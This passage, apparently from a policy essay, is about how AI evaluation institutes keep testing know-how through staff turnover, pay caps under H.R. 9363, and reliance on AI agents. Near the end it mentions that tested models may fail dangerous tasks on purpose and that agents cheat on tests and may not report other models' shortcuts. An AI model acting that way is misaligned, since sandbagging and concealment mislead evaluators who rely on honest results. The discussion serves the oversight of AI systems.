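An AI testing team could probably recover faster, since it doesn't need to build a chemical plant. But NNSA was trying to reproduce a material that had not changed in 20 years, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A team that stopped for a year would have to relearn its old methods and work out which no longer suited the new models, though some of what it had lost would have gone out of date anyway.

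### Who leaves, and when

A change of president drives out fewer career civil servants than some news reports suggest. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the records of about 3.5 million federal employees outside the Defense Department from 1988 to 2011. In an average year, 6.2% left. The rate was 4.4% in grades 13 to 15, the top of the standard pay scale, and 8.0% among the most senior career managers.

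In a president's first year, the departure rate among those senior managers rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about 110 extra departures. It rose by only 0.2 points among supervisors, and the researchers found little effect on the workforce as a whole. The effect was largest where an agency's mission clashed with the president's politics. Vanderbilt University (2017) reported that the departure rate for senior managers in such agencies rose from 8% to 10.2% a year. *Ideology and performance in public organizations* similarly found heavy turnover among political appointees but almost no turnover linked to elections among civil servants.

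These averages are reassuring about resignations but are weak evidence about mass layoffs like those of 2025. AI evaluators may also leave more readily than most civil servants because they can easily find other jobs. Bolton and colleagues found that federal employees were generally more likely to leave when local unemployment was low.

Presidential attention may help an agency keep its staff. Employees were less likely to leave when the president's State of the Union address discussed their agency's subject, possibly because they expected to influence new policy. The White House's growing interest in the US center could therefore lead some people to stay, even if it makes others worry about the center's independence.

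There is little public evidence on turnover among technical staff at the testing institutes. In November 2026 ABC News reported that the US center had "experienced departures", on top of losing two directors, but did not say how many people had left or from which jobs. At UK AISI, the April 2026 sabotage study and the Mythos 5 investigation had some of the same staff, which suggests that one team stayed largely intact for six months but doesn't show whether staff stayed elsewhere in the institute. Each institute could publish how many technical staff left each year and how long they had worked there.

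#### Pay and the cap of 15

H.R. 9363, the bill to establish the US center by statute, would make it easier to hire experts. Under the amended text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary could appoint up to 15 scientists and engineers without following the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. The center could pay them up to the vice president's salary, which is generous for a civil servant but less than many senior researchers earn at AI companies.

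The cap is carelessly worded. It applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's power to hire ordinary staff. Read literally, it could limit the whole center to 15 people. Lawmakers almost certainly meant it to cover only the specially paid experts, but they could remove the doubt by changing one word.

When Representative Obernolte withdrew his amendment to lift the cap, he acknowledged that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call.

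How much the cap matters depends on the budget. If each expert cost $400,000 a year including overheads, 15 would cost $6 million, or 30% of the $20 million that the bill authorizes. A center that small might not want many more. But at the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, the same 15 experts would cost only 6% of the budget.

Obernolte's broader draft with Representative Trahan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would authorize $300 million over three years and let the center pay experts more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would give the center more work, including certifying the organizations that audit AI developers. A Senate bill, S. 3952, also has a section on expanding the authority to hire technical experts.

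H.R. 9363 doesn't set a length for the special appointments. Short contracts could attract people who want to return to a company or university, but such contracts waste a lot of training. Suppose a new evaluator needs six months to learn the center's methods and spends the last three months teaching a successor. A two-year contract would leave 15 months of full work, while a four-year contract would leave 39. A manager who can't match company salaries could possibly offer longer contracts instead.

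### The chance of losing a method

Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, which is far above the federal average. If only one evaluator knows a method, the program has a 30% chance of losing it that year. If three know it and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that all three leave is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

People don't always leave independently, though. A minister might close the office, or a company might hire the whole team. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance each year that everyone leaves at once. With one trained person, the risk of losing the method becomes 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3), or 0.37. With three, it is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.027), or about 0.12.

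| People in the office who know the method | Risk if they leave independently | Risk with a 0.1 chance that all leave at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Training a second person halves the risk, but training a fifth reduces it very little. The risk can't fall below 0.1 however many people in the office know the method, even if staff leave much less often. At the 4.4% departure rate that Bolton and colleagues found for grades 13 to 15, the risk is 0.14 with one trained person and 0.10 with three.

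To get the risk of losing the method below 0.1, the program needs someone outside the office who knows it. Suppose it trains two people inside and one at a university, who also has a 0.3 chance of leaving but wouldn't be affected if the office closed. The program loses the method only if the university researcher leaves and nobody inside remains, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.05. That is less than half the risk with three people inside. If the program replaces everyone who leaves at the end of each year, it has a 20% chance of losing the method at least once over a four-year presidential term, compared with 41% if all three work in the office.

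The advantage disappears if the same minister pays for the university post and would cut both at once. It also shrinks if the university researcher falls behind. With a 50% chance that a researcher who stays is too out of date to help, the yearly risk rises to nearly 0.12, about the same as with three people in the office. An outside expert therefore needs regular practice on current models.

### Six ways to keep a method in use

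The costs in this table are rough guesses for a program with ten staff.

| Measure | Likely cost | Limit where the work is classified |
|---|---|---|
| Paired ownership of methods | Half a day a week for each second owner | Both owners need the same security clearance |
| Rerunning old evaluations | Two weeks for each new employee, plus computing | New staff may wait months for permission to see the old results |
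| Open tools | One engineer to maintain the software and help outside users | The program can share software but not secret test questions |
| Secondments | One person away for six months | Visitors from companies or other countries may be excluded |
| Outside grantees | $500,000 a year for two researchers | Grantees may have to practice on harmless substitutes |
| Agreements to rehire former staff | $10,000 a year for each person | Clearances can lapse after people leave |

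Paired ownership means two people have each run a method recently, perhaps within the past six months. Reading a colleague's instructions doesn't count, because the reader won't discover what they leave out. A manager should pair people from different teams where possible, since close colleagues may leave for the same company. Paired ownership is the best first step for a small program because it deals with the most common loss, one person resigning.

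New staff can also test the written instructions by using them to rerun an old evaluation while the original evaluator still works there. Suppose a model originally completed 24 of 40 tasks, but completes only 13 when a new employee follows the instructions. The original evaluator checks the logs and realizes that she always gave the model a second attempt after a software crash, which she had never thought to write down. The rerun requires an unchanged model, so the program should keep copies of some downloadable models in case companies withdraw the private ones.

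Reruns are easy to postpone because they produce no new findings. NNSA similarly put off work at its Fogbank pilot plant. When it finally paid for more work there, staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected Fogbank's quality, but they did less of this work than planned. A manager could protect reruns by making them part of every new employee's first month.

UK AISI has made its evaluation software, Inspect, free for anyone to use. Open tools like this let a program hire people who already know its software, and let former staff keep practicing elsewhere. If the institute closed, other researchers could continue to run and improve the software. But software mainly preserves explicit knowledge. Two teams could use Inspect to run the same test and get different scores because one gave the model better instructions. The program should therefore publish complete examples of evaluations,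 including logs from failed attempts and notes on how the evaluators interpreted them.

In a secondment, an employee works temporarily for another organization. H.R. 9363 would allow exchanges with foreign institutes and require a yearly report to Congress on gaps in the US center's staffing, with recommendations that could include temporary assignments from other agencies or outside organizations. An American evaluator who spent six months at UK AISI could teach the center's methods there and bring British ones home. Secondments from companies are riskier. Visiting employees may know how their company's models behave, but they should not help test those models or see confidential information about a competitor's. A host may also offer a visitor a permanent job, though the program that sent the visitor loses less if the visitor's new colleagues still share their methods with it.

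Outside grantees can provide the independent copy of a method that is needed according to the calculation. The program could pay a university to run the method twice a year and report any differences, rather than just store instructions. For biological weapons tests, the university might measure how much a model helps beginners grow a harmless microbe. That would preserve the experimental method, but not the judgment about which steps matter for a real weapon.

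A laboratory that will always do secret work can preserve more knowledge internally. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its national security magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing what its staff know, including new ways to teach people about weapons. An AI program that keeps its most sensitive tests at such a laboratory could use the laboratory's archives and training, but the knowledge kept there would still depend on one government.

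Former employees are useful in an emergency because they already know the work. A program could pay them a small retainer and ask for five days of work a year, which would also keep them in practice. Civil service rules may prevent an agency from promising someone a job, but the special hiring power in H.R. 9363 could help it rehire people quickly. Each returning expert would use one of the 15 places, so the center would need to keep a few free.

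Rehiring agreements have two serious weaknesses. Many former evaluators will work for AI companies, and can't fairly test their new employer's models or its competitors'. A government that has closed a program is also unlikely to rehire its staff. The program could ask a university or nonprofit to sign a second agreement with the same people, so that it can hire them if the government doesn't.

### What AI agents can take over

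AI agents can already do much of the routine work of evaluation, such as writing test software, running hundreds of attempts overnight and reading more logs than any person could. A new employee could also use an agent with access to a program's old logs, code and messages to find out why someone chose a particular time limit three years earlier. Agents could make reruns much less work by repeating every old evaluation each month and reporting unexpected changes.

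All this mostly preserves explicit knowledge, but AI agents may help preserve some tacit knowledge too. If an experienced evaluator corrects an agent's work for a year, her successor might learn things from those corrections that the evaluator could not have explained. The program should save the corrections with the original logs.

Agents could also make a program more fragile. Suppose they let one evaluator do the work of three, and the manager cuts the other two posts. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of losing the method would rise from 0.12 to 0.37, unless the agents can do the work without an expert. A manager should use part of the time saved to train a second person.

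The program may also depend on a company for the agent. If the government imposed a ban like the one on Anthropic's products, the program could lose its best record of how the work was done. The program should store that record in a form that people and other models can use, and occasionally run the procedures with a second company's agent or a downloadable model. A downloadable model is also easier to use on the isolated computers that hold classified work.

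Some judgments still need experienced people. When a model does badly on a dangerous task, someone has to decide whether it lacks the ability, needs better instructions or is failing on purpose. An AI agent can suggest explanations, but it may share the tested model's weaknesses, especially if the same company built both. Agents also cheat on tests, so a program can't assume an agent will report every shortcut another model took.

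Relationships with companies are also hard to automate. An AI agent can find the right phone number and draft a message, but a company engineer may be more willing to admit a problem to someone who has handled earlier problems discreetly. When a result could delay a release or embarrass a minister, a named official should take responsibility for it.

As agents improve, they will be able to do more of the work that now needs experienced staff, so a program should test what they can do. A manager could take ten old evaluations, hide a known error in each, and ask both an agent and the newest employee to find the errors. If the agent finds nine and the employee finds four, the employee needs more training but can safely rely on the agent for some checks. If both miss that a model failed on purpose in two of the evaluations, the program still depends on whoever first noticed this, and should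 ask that person to start training a successor.
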